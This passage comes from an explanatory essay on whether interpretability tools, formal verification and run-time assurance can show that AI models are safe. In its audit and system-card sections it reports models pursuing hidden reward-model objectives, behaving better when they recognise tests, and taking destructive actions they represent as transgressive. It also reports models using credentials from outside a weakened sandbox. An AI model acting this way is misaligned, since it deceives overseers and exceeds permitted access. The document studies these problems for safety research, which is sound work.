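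The sparsity penalty used to train a sparse autoencoder makes it underestimate the strength of features. Suppose a single feature has a direction of length 1 and a true strength of a. The autoencoder picks the non-negative f that minimises (a − f)² + λf, which is a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.8, and a feature of strength 0.15 comes out as zero. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) presents a variant of the method designed to reduce this distortion.

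The model computes with all of h, including the remainder h − h′ that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, so the remainder can't be assumed to be noise. It can contain features so weak that the penalty removes them, features that the autoencoder had no room for, and information that does not take the form of separate directions. Rare features are especially likely to be left in the remainder. Adding a feature to the list lowers the average loss by p(a − λ/2)², where p is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, so a feature with the same a that is active a thousand times less often lowers the loss a thousand times less. A mechanism that operates only in unusual and dangerous circumstances would therefore be among the last added to the list, unless the researchers deliberately included many such circumstances in the recordings.

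Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so it is hard to check the list of features a sparse autoencoder produces. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested autoencoders on synthetic data made from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Synthetic data may be harder or easier than real data, but the result is a reason not to assume that a long list of sensible-looking features is nearly complete.

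In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested ways to detect harmful intent in prompts that used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's training. The jailbreaks in the test had not appeared in the training examples. The team expected a classifier built on a few readable features from a sparse autoencoder to handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better than ordinary linear probes, because it should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. But the linear probes performed almost perfectly, and the autoencoder features did worse. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

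Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar result across many datasets. They chose difficult conditions in which they thought autoencoders should have an advantage, such as very few examples or wrong labels. Averaged over the datasets, logistic regression on the raw activations outperformed the autoencoders in every condition. In a post about the work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe being misled several times by promising gains that vanished once they found a strong, simple baseline.

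Both experiments tested how well the tools detect a property that the researchers had already labelled, which is what probes are designed to do. Sparse autoencoders may be useful for suggesting what to look for, and Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out other uses. But a probe is probably the better choice for an auditor who already knows what to look for.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are meant to explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, which neither of the previous tools does. Each graph covers one prompt and one output token. To build one, the researcher first replaces some of the model's layers with a more readable substitute, trained to reproduce their outputs using sparse features. An error term makes up any difference between the substitute and the original on this prompt. The researcher then holds the attention pattern fixed to calculate how much each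 feature contributes to each later one. Removing weak connections and grouping features with similar meanings produces a diagram leading from the prompt to the output.

When a prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the diagram shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Identifying Texas is a real intermediate step that does not appear in the model's output.

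Anthropic researchers, who published this example in 2025, found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that the cases they present are successes, and that even these reveal only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Because the method holds the attention pattern fixed, the graph does not explain why the model attended to some words and not others. The error terms are a further gap. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a small study of two simple prompts about capitals, found that on average only 53% of the influence from prompt to output ran through the features in the simplified graph. The rest ran through parts that the graph did not explain.

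A graph also describes only one prompt, and the same model may produce "Austin" by another route when someone phrases the question differently.

### Changing the activations to see what happens

A diagram of influences is still a hypothesis. Researchers test it by changing the activations while the model runs and checking the output. They can remove a feature (ablation), strengthen it (steering) or swap it for another. When the Anthropic team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model output "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it was using the intermediate step.

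The most detailed recent work of this kind is by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for internal representations of things that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to h would affect the final layer at the same position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

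J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies any h by J and then applies the step that normally turns the final layer's output into token scores, producing a ranked list of words. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying out a sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence, and the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

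To test whether these representations matter, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the internal direction for the chosen item, such as soccer, with the direction for another, such as rugby. The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They then took a fuller recording of each concept and split it in two. The part the lens could read accounted for only 6–7% of the recording's variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest worked in 5%, and that effect disappeared when they stopped the concept from re-entering the readable part in later layers.

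This is strong causal evidence about what the model can report, but weaker evidence about everything else it does. According to Anthropic, a Claude model that could not use its lens-readable representations still conversed normally, recalled simple facts and used correct grammar, but it lost its capacity for more complex reasoning. The readable part accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations at any layer. The lens produces mostly noise in the first third of the model, and its basic form can find only concepts that correspond to a single token.

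A large intervention can push activations to values that no real prompt would produce, and the model's response is then weak evidence of how it behaves in normal use. If removing a feature has no effect, the feature may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may be performing the same function. Researchers can remove only features that their tools have found.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and operators can read it without special tools. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 was generally a good guide to what the model went on to do, so operators should read it.

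A model's written reasoning still shows only part of its computation. Gurnee and colleagues found a model doing arithmetic that it did not write down, and a model can also weigh more important considerations without writing them down. Written reasoning may also be becoming less informative. In June 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5's reasoning text as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, and OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its reasoning reveals less about its behaviour. Developers can accidentally make this worse by penalising a model for writing down bad intentions, because it may learn to leave them out of the text while still having them.

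### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers test whether these tools can catch a dangerous model by building a model with a known fault and asking other people to find the fault. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited biases on the list that it had not been trained to exploit. It had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, which it did not readily disclose.

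Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only black-box access and did not find it.

The experiment supports the case for deeper access, but it does not isolate the value of interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data for clues. The sample is also small. If each team with full access had only a 37% chance of success, all three would still succeed about one time in twenty. And all four teams examined the same model with the same fault, so the results provide little evidence of how often auditors would find a different fault.

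Later tools reduce the dependence on training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. One copy turns h into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild h from that description alone. Training rewards the pair more for closer reconstructions. On a benchmark where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it, and some succeeded without access to the model's training data.

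The descriptions are easy to read, which is also a reason for caution. Training rewards a description for letting the second copy rebuild h, but not directly for being true or for meaning the same thing to a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings by other methods.

The J-lens also picked up planted faults. In a model trained to satisfy the biases of reward models, it surfaced the words "reward" and "bias". In another, which tended to write malicious code, it surfaced "secretly" and "trick". Such words are easier to recognise as significant when the model is already known to be faulty. An auditor of an ordinary model would have to notice them among thousands of others, many of them harmless. Even "trick" could appear because a user had asked about card magic.

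### What interpretability has contributed to system cards

Anthropic now uses these tools on models before releasing them. In February 2026, it examined Claude Opus 4.6 with attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Natural language autoencoders revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 internally treated a situation as a test without mentioning it.

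A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than it does elsewhere, which makes behavioural results harder to trust. Researchers can measure this effect, which behavioural tests alone cannot reveal, by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and seeing whether its behaviour gets worse. Suppressing it in Opus 4.6 modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, according to the system card as recounted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. In Opus 4.7, the increase in deceptive behaviour was larger than in earlier models, according to allthings.how.

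Interpretability also helped to explain some of Mythos 5's misbehaviour. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and Anthropic found internal signs that it was representing these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Without that evidence, an observer might have blamed the behaviour on a failure to understand the situation. Teaching the model more about what is forbidden would be unlikely to solve the problem.

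Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as low. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model through a public-style interface and examined whether it would dramatically speed up AI research, but explicitly did not try to assess its alignment. The public therefore depends mainly on Anthropic's own assessment of the risk from misalignment.

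The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how Anthropic obtained them. An investigator with interpretability tools goes through each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the model's belief that it is being tested to a specific choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

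Mythos 5.2 also behaved better than its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, in a sandbox test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which could not be solved without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Greater awareness of being tested is unlikely to explain all of this difference, because Opus 5.5 had about the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1 but used outside files or credentials in only 3.3% of tasks. The awareness scores come from a different set of transcripts, so this comparison is rough.

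As cheema points out, the 43% figure measures how often awareness shaped a choice. It does not measure whether the choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much. The suppression experiments on earlier models are examples of the kind of measurement that would help. Anthropic accepts that the higher rate makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### How much a clean audit is worth

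These successes all involved finding something. An auditor who finds signs of a harmful mechanism can test it by changing the activations, and one confirmed mechanism is enough to show that the model has a problem. But if the auditor finds nothing, they can conclude much less, because they would get the same result whether the model was sound or they had missed a fault.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that a tool can miss information a model is using. They gave the model a passage in the past tense and asked it to predict the next word. The model chose a word in the right tense, so it was using the passage's tense, but "past" never appeared in the J-lens. When they asked the model when the events took place, "past" did appear for the same passage. The model used the information both times, but the lens detected it only when the model had to name it. The lens could likewise miss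 a harmful tendency if it might operate without the model needing to put it into words.

A complete account of a network would be one way to show that it contains no harmful mechanism, but current tools are far from providing such an account. Sparse autoencoders leave some of the network's activity unexplained, developers of attribution graphs found them satisfactory for a quarter of prompts, and the J-lens captures at most a tenth of the variance. Even if an account fully explained what a model did on every prompt tried so far, a different account might also fit.

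The other way is to measure how often an audit finds faults that are there. Call this detection rate d, and suppose that the auditor starts out thinking there is a probability P that the model has a serious hidden fault. If the audit never condemns a sound model, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a fault after a clean result:

P(1 − d) / (P(1 − d) + 1 − P)

If 10% of models are faulty (P) and the audit catches 75% of the faulty ones (d), then of 1,000 models, 100 would be faulty and the audit would catch 75 of them. The other 25 would pass along with the 900 sound models, so the chance that a passing model is faulty would be 25/925, or about 2.7%.

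| Detection rate | Faulty models that pass, out of 100 | Chance that a passing model is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 75% | 25 | 2.7% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.11% |

Reducing the chance of a fault from 10% to 2.7% is useful, but it may not be enough. In the running example, suppose a faulty assistant would cause one severe failure a week. A 2.7% chance of such a fault adds 52 × 0.027 ≈ 1.4 expected severe failures a year, which already exceeds the operator's limit of one.

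The 75% detection rate is an assumption that is hard to justify. Researchers can measure the rate for faults they planted, but the operator needs the rate for faults that arise by accident. Researchers generally plant an objective with a short, focused round of training, which may leave a clearer trace than months of ordinary training. If auditors caught 75% of planted faults but only 20% of natural ones, a clean audit would lower the probability of a fault only from 10% to 8.2%.

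A second audit helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. Two independent audits at 75% would lower the probability to about 0.7%, but it would stay at 2.7% if both had the same blind spot.

### Whether interpretability can become a reliable check

Dario Amodei made the best-known case for optimism in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hopes developers will one day examine models much as doctors examine patients with MRI scans, and he set Anthropic the goal of interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His main reason is that a model that hides its intentions could pass every behavioural test, but its internals might still reveal them. He also thinks interpretability should serve as a test set, kept separate from the methods used to train the model, so that a good result is not merely what the training aimed for. While the tools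 improve, auditors can practise on models with deliberately planted faults.

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) is in effect a reply from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked on both negative studies of sparse autoencoders. He doubts that any currently foreseeable method will give high confidence that a very capable model is not deceiving people. Interpretability tools make errors and miss features, and researchers cannot tell how much the tools have missed. He expects behavioural methods to fall short as well. He concludes that interpretability deserves investment as one of several layers of protection, but that nobody should count on it being sufficient alone.

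In defence of Amodei's view, sparse autoencoders were only one tool, newer ones have already found things in released models that behavioural tests missed, and his date has not yet passed. But his goal is to detect most problems, and the table shows that even a method that caught 90% of them would leave about a one in a hundred chance of a fault. A developer could reach Amodei's goal and still need everything that Nanda recommends. Anthropic's present practice is close to what Nanda describes. For Mythos 5.2, the company relied on interpretability, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

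Keeping interpretability separate from training may also be difficult. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in the J-lens during uninterrupted tasks, and the model's behaviour improved. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed those representations, so the representations did affect behaviour. But a developer who trains a model this way can no longer treat the appearance of "honest" in the lens as independent evidence of honesty.

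The strongest argument for combining methods is that they tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose that behavioural tests catch half of all serious faults and interpretability catches 75%. If the misses are independent, 12.5% of faulty models pass both checks, and a 10% prior probability of a serious fault falls to about 1.4% for a model that passes both. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test will pass the behavioural check, but its activations may still show that it recognised the test. Both checks can miss a fault that appears only in circumstances nobody thought to try, because testing then produces neither the bad behaviour nor the activations that would reveal it.

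## What can be proved about a fixed network and the system around it

Formal verification addresses faults that appear only in circumstances nobody thought to test, because a proof covers every input in a stated set. It works directly from the weights and needs no explanation of what they mean. In practice, it is limited by the size and type of the network, and by how precisely people can state what they want to prove.

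### A proof for a network with two units

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The network has a sum unit and a difference unit. Both are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which apply the same cut-off at zero as the collision-avoidance networks. Suppose the specification requires that y never be negative. A million random tests would find no violation, but they would leave infinitely many inputs untried.

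The cheapest way to attempt a proof is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so does the output of the sum unit. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, the output of the difference unit lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first gives

−1 ≤ y ≤ 2

This is correct but too loose to prove that y ≥ 0. For y to reach −1, the sum unit would have to be 0 while the difference unit was 1. The first requires both inputs to be 0 and the second requires x₁ to be 1, so y cannot reach −1. The method misses this because it treats the two units as independent. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, accepts that such approximations can produce "stupid mistakes" but often work well in practice.

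A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, explain it using a network whose first layer has the same two units. If h lies between −1 and 1, then max(0, h) never rises above the straight line (h + 1)/2. Replacing the difference unit with this line gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + 3x₂ − 1)/2 ≥ −1/2

The bound has improved from −1 to −1/2, which is still not enough. To finish the proof, split the inputs into two cases:

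- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the difference unit outputs x₁ − x₂, so y = 2x₂.
- If x₁ < x₂, the difference unit outputs 0, so y = x₁ + x₂.

Neither expression can be negative, so the property holds for every permitted input.

The sum unit did not need to be split into cases because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. But each unit whose input can be positive or negative may double the number of cases. Ten such units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Modern verifiers therefore calculate bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose.

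A verifier is sound if everything it claims to have proved is true, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. A method that uses only ranges is sound but incomplete. Adding splitting makes the method complete, but it may then take far too long to run.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Before 2017, verification tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied verification to networks with a practical purpose, those in an early prototype of the neural version of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. The prototype had 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Developers had previously tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out a fault between the tested points.

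Reluplex searches for a counterexample by combining the network's equations with a statement that the property is false and looking for numbers that satisfy all of them. It temporarily allows a unit's output not to match its input and repairs the mismatch later. If a unit keeps needing repair, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is positive and one where it is not. If no case has a solution, there is no counterexample and the property holds.

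| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time for completed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "no alert" stays below a set limit (lower is better) | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Under similar conditions, "no alert" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "no alert" (two versions) | 42 for each version | All proved | 11 hours |
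| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is "no alert" or a weak left turn | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

These times are long for such small networks, but checking 2³⁰⁰ cases would have been impossible. Katz and colleagues often had to split on only about a tenth of the units and could settle the rest without splitting.

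The refuted properties were informative too. In the last row, the counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original lookup table for which simulations had already given some evidence, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 refutations in the second row arose because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The developers decided this was acceptable, which means the specification was at fault.

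Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network once, but no known method is fast in every case at finding one or proving that none exists. For a fixed ReLU network and a bounded set of inputs, a complete verifier will eventually reach an answer, but no verifier can do this for all computer programs.

### How far verifiers reach now

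Researchers compare their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven took part in the latest round, in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

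The ACAS Xu properties that took Reluplex days are now routine to check. Three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, often needed about two seconds per query. Like most of the strongest tools, it uses a graphics processor to calculate straight-line bounds like those in the worked example, and splits cases where necessary. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. The next table shows how its results varied.

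| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu prototype | 13,000 each | The ten Reluplex properties | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers trained to be provably robust | Not given | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 27 | 11 | 22 |
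| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The difficulty of verification does not depend only on the number of parameters. VGG16 has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but the verifier proved every VGG16 property it was given. Some of those properties allow only a few pixels to change, which leaves most units with little uncertainty. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) made this point about earlier tools, which could handle only networks with few neurons or properties with few changing inputs. The transformer queries were also harder by design, because the benchmark excluded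 images that a basic method could verify.

The transformer results matter most for language models, which use the same attention mechanism. Attention is difficult to bound because it gives each position a share of the total weight, and the shares must add up to 1. Suppose two positions both carry the value 1, and each has a share between 0.2 and 0.8. Their weighted average must be 1, but a verifier that bounds the two shares separately allows totals from 0.4 to 1.6, and this error grows through later layers. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) both address bounding attention. Even so, GPT-3 is more than two million times larger than the transformers in the competition.

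One tool, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 transformer properties. The benchmark cannot confirm these results because its creators also removed images with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always returned "proved" would have got the same perfect score.

Verifiers make mistakes. In a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, even α,β-CROWN received one penalty for an incorrect result. Across the main track, NeuralSAT received 94 penalties and nnenum 58. The organisers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparable check for a claimed proof. They hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

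A property proved of a network can also fail on the computer that runs it, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while chips round their results. This can happen when the property holds only by a tiny margin. The verifier Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues said that their precautions increased confidence in its answers but did not guarantee them.

### Proofs about what a language model generates

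Some researchers get around the size of language models by proving properties of their outputs for a fixed prompt. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a program can follow the most likely continuations and add up their probabilities. Suppose it finds continuations with a combined probability of 70% that satisfy a rule, and others with a combined probability of 5% that break it. The remaining 25% could go either way, so the probability of breaking the rule must be between 5% and 30%. *BEAVER* (2025) takes this approach, and *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) checks properties that unfold over several steps of text generation.

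Computing such bounds requires no knowledge of the internals beyond the token probabilities, but it is hard to make them tight enough. Establishing the limit of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ in the running example would require exploring enough continuations that the rest have a combined probability no greater than that. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of just 20 tokens. Even then, the result would cover only one prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an open challenge to adapt established methods for estimating rare events to language models.

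Another proposal is to use mathematical correspondences between transformers and automata, which are simple abstract machines with a well-developed theory. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues for this approach as an alternative to relying on benchmarks. The approach's value for safety will depend on whether the correspondences can cover models as large as those people use.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

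Researchers who understand how a network works may be able to prove something about it much faster than by checking every case. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to read a short list of numbers and output the largest.

If each of four positions can hold any of 64 numbers, a brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. But if the attention mechanism gives most weight to the largest number and the rest of the network copies that number to the output, much of the proof reduces to checking that the larger number in each pair gets enough extra weight. There are only 64², or 4,096, ordered pairs.

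The hard part is bounding the error wherever the network departs from the explanation. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on accuracy. The main obstacle was small departures with no apparent pattern, because a short proof has to allow for all of them combining in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel out in practice.

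This tests an explanation more strictly than checking whether it fits the examples researchers tried. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to networks trained on an algebra problem for which others had published competing explanations. Those explanations alone did not yield useful bounds. The paper's more complete explanation yielded them for many of the networks, but not all. *Modular Addition without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a type of layer that the first study had left out.

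All of these networks are tiny and perform tasks with an exact right answer. The proofs also concern average accuracy. A guarantee of 95% accuracy would show an impressive understanding of the network, but it would still allow one failure in 20, and the failures could all fall on the inputs that matter most.

### Robustness is not the same as safety

Most of the image properties in the competition are about local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x if every input within a small distance ε of x receives the same label as x. This rules out a well-known type of failure. For example, Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph in which changing a single pixel makes a network mistake a red traffic light for a green one.

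A locally robust answer can still be wrong. The two vision transformers in the competition classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Some definitions of local robustness also require the correct label, but that guarantee applies only around images that somebody has already labelled. A proof that a network handles one photograph consistently does not extend to a photograph of the same object from a different angle, and no practical number of such proofs would cover everything that a car's camera might see.

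Training a network to be easier to verify can also make it less accurate. One of the competition's classifiers, trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 8/255, labelled 57% of test images correctly. The verifier could prove robustness for only 35% of them.

Local robustness makes even less sense as a general goal for text, where a small change to the input can change the correct answer. "Take two tablets" and "take twenty tablets" differ by a few letters, but a medical assistant should treat them differently.

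The ACAS Xu properties come closer to safety because they cover whole ranges of encounters and specify what advice the aircraft should receive. But Katz and colleagues did not prove that aircraft following the advice would avoid collisions, which they left for future work. Bak and Tran later analysed the closed loop, assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that obey advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight. Even under these favourable assumptions, they found encounters that ended in a collision. These collisions don't contradict the earlier proofs, which covered the advice from individual networks rather than the safety of passengers and people on the ground.

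### The specification problem

Bensalem and colleagues think the lack of exact specifications is a major reason guarantees are harder to obtain for machine learning than for conventional software. Developers often use machine learning because they cannot write down the required behaviour. They instead give the network examples, which do not define the required behaviour in all other cases.

The competition's safeNLP benchmark is an attempt to specify behaviour over text. It covers two tasks: recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and recognising medical queries. For a given sentence, the benchmark includes variations with the same meaning, and a language model converts each one into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all of these lists.

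α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries, proving 418 and refuting 662. It is hard to say what either number means for users. The box contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample need not be something that a person could type. Other ways of asking the same question may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. And the proof covers only the small classifier, taking the output of the much larger language model as given.

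"Causes no harm" is much harder to define than "asks whether this is a robot". A list of forbidden words would block a doctor asking about overdoses and miss a dangerous instruction written in ordinary language. A developer could instead train a second network to score how harmful an answer is, and try to prove that the score always stays low. But the second network would make mistakes, so an answer could be harmful even if its score were proved to be low.

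The text of an answer may not contain enough information to determine whether it is harmful. The same instructions for a pump could help an engineer repair a water system or help an attacker damage it. Whether they cause harm depends on who reads them, what that person already knows and what they do next. An exact definition of a harmful answer would therefore need to describe how the answer affects the world.

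Narrower properties are easier to specify. For example, an agent must not write to files outside a given folder or make a payment without a valid approval code. Engineers can define these rules exactly and sometimes prove that a system follows them. A long list of such rules can prevent a lot of harm, but nobody knows how to show that the list is complete.

### The guaranteed-safe programme

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues took up the missing description of the world in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose that developers of high-stakes systems supply three things:

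- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which of those effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it does not

A small example already exists for electricity grids. In one benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, neural networks predict how to run a grid at a given level of demand. The world model consists of the equations for how power flows through the lines. The specification limits the flow on each line, the output of each generator and the voltage. The verifier tries to prove that the network's predictions never exceed these limits by more than a set tolerance when demand varies around a known starting point. One verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 62 of the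 69 properties and refuted six.

For a general assistant, the world model would have to connect text and computer commands to effects on people. Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect anyone to write such a model by hand, but suggest that AI systems could help build it. They also describe weaker options for each component, so a developer could start with a rough model and a probabilistic guarantee.

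Andrew Dickson challenged the idea in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), though he does not object to proofs about software. His main objection is that a proof concerns symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can be no better than the model that connects the two. Some of the threats that worry people most, such as new DNA sequences that could produce dangerous organisms, depend on biology that nobody can model accurately enough. Even with an accurate model, predictions would require detailed measurements of the current state of people, buildings and machines. Dickson doubts that AI will remove these obstacles before dangerous systems arrive. He also argues that a certificate cannot establish that a distant physical device still matches its description, so someone would have to keep inspecting the device.

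Supporters reply that a world model only has to include everything that might happen, not predict exactly what will. For example, an engineer who doesn't know how slippery a road is can still prove that a car will stop in time if grip is above some minimum. Engineers already rely on such cautious models for bridges and aircraft. Developers can also limit the system to tasks that have a cautious model and shut it down if measurements stop agreeing with the model.

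This is a good answer for the car and the grid, but it is weaker for Dickson's biological example. A model that includes every effect a new DNA sequence might have would include disaster for almost every sequence, so the verifier would have to reject nearly all of them. The system would be safe but of little use to a biologist. Even in the small examples, much depends on the model. According to the grid benchmark's own description, its variations in demand do not exactly match physical laws. In a benchmark about keeping a small drone stable, the world model is itself a neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion.

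Researchers at Stony Brook University used an AI coding agent to build Vibecheck, the runner-up verifier in the 2026 competition, in two months. It settled nearly as many queries as α,β-CROWN and recorded no incorrect results. This supports the hope that AI can make verifiers much easier to build. It provides little evidence that AI can produce a trustworthy world model, because researchers can check a verifier's claimed counterexample by running the network but have no equivalent check for a world model.

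The British research agency ARIA has backed the idea with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme. So far, tools have completed proofs using all three components mostly for small controllers and predictors of this kind. A general assistant still lacks an adequate world model and an agreed specification, and current verifiers are far from able to handle its network.

### Run-time assurance

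An engineer may not need to prove anything about the network if a simpler component can always override it. Run-time assurance is based on this idea, which Lui Sha set out for conventional software in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The system has a complex main controller, a simple backup controller and a monitor that switches between them. The main controller runs most of the time because it performs better. The monitor switches to the backup before the system can reach a state from which the backup could not keep it safe.

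US Air Force F-16s use a version of this to avoid hitting the ground. If the aircraft gets so low that only an immediate recovery will save it, the automatic system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The main controller here is the pilot. The designers only had to know how the aircraft moves, where the ground is and how to recover. They did not have to understand the pilot's brain or predict why a pilot might lose consciousness.

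A car approaching a stationary obstacle shows how the proof works. Suppose that a neural network drives the car, and that the backup controller simply brakes at 5 m/s². At speed v, the car needs a stopping distance of

v² / (2 × 5)

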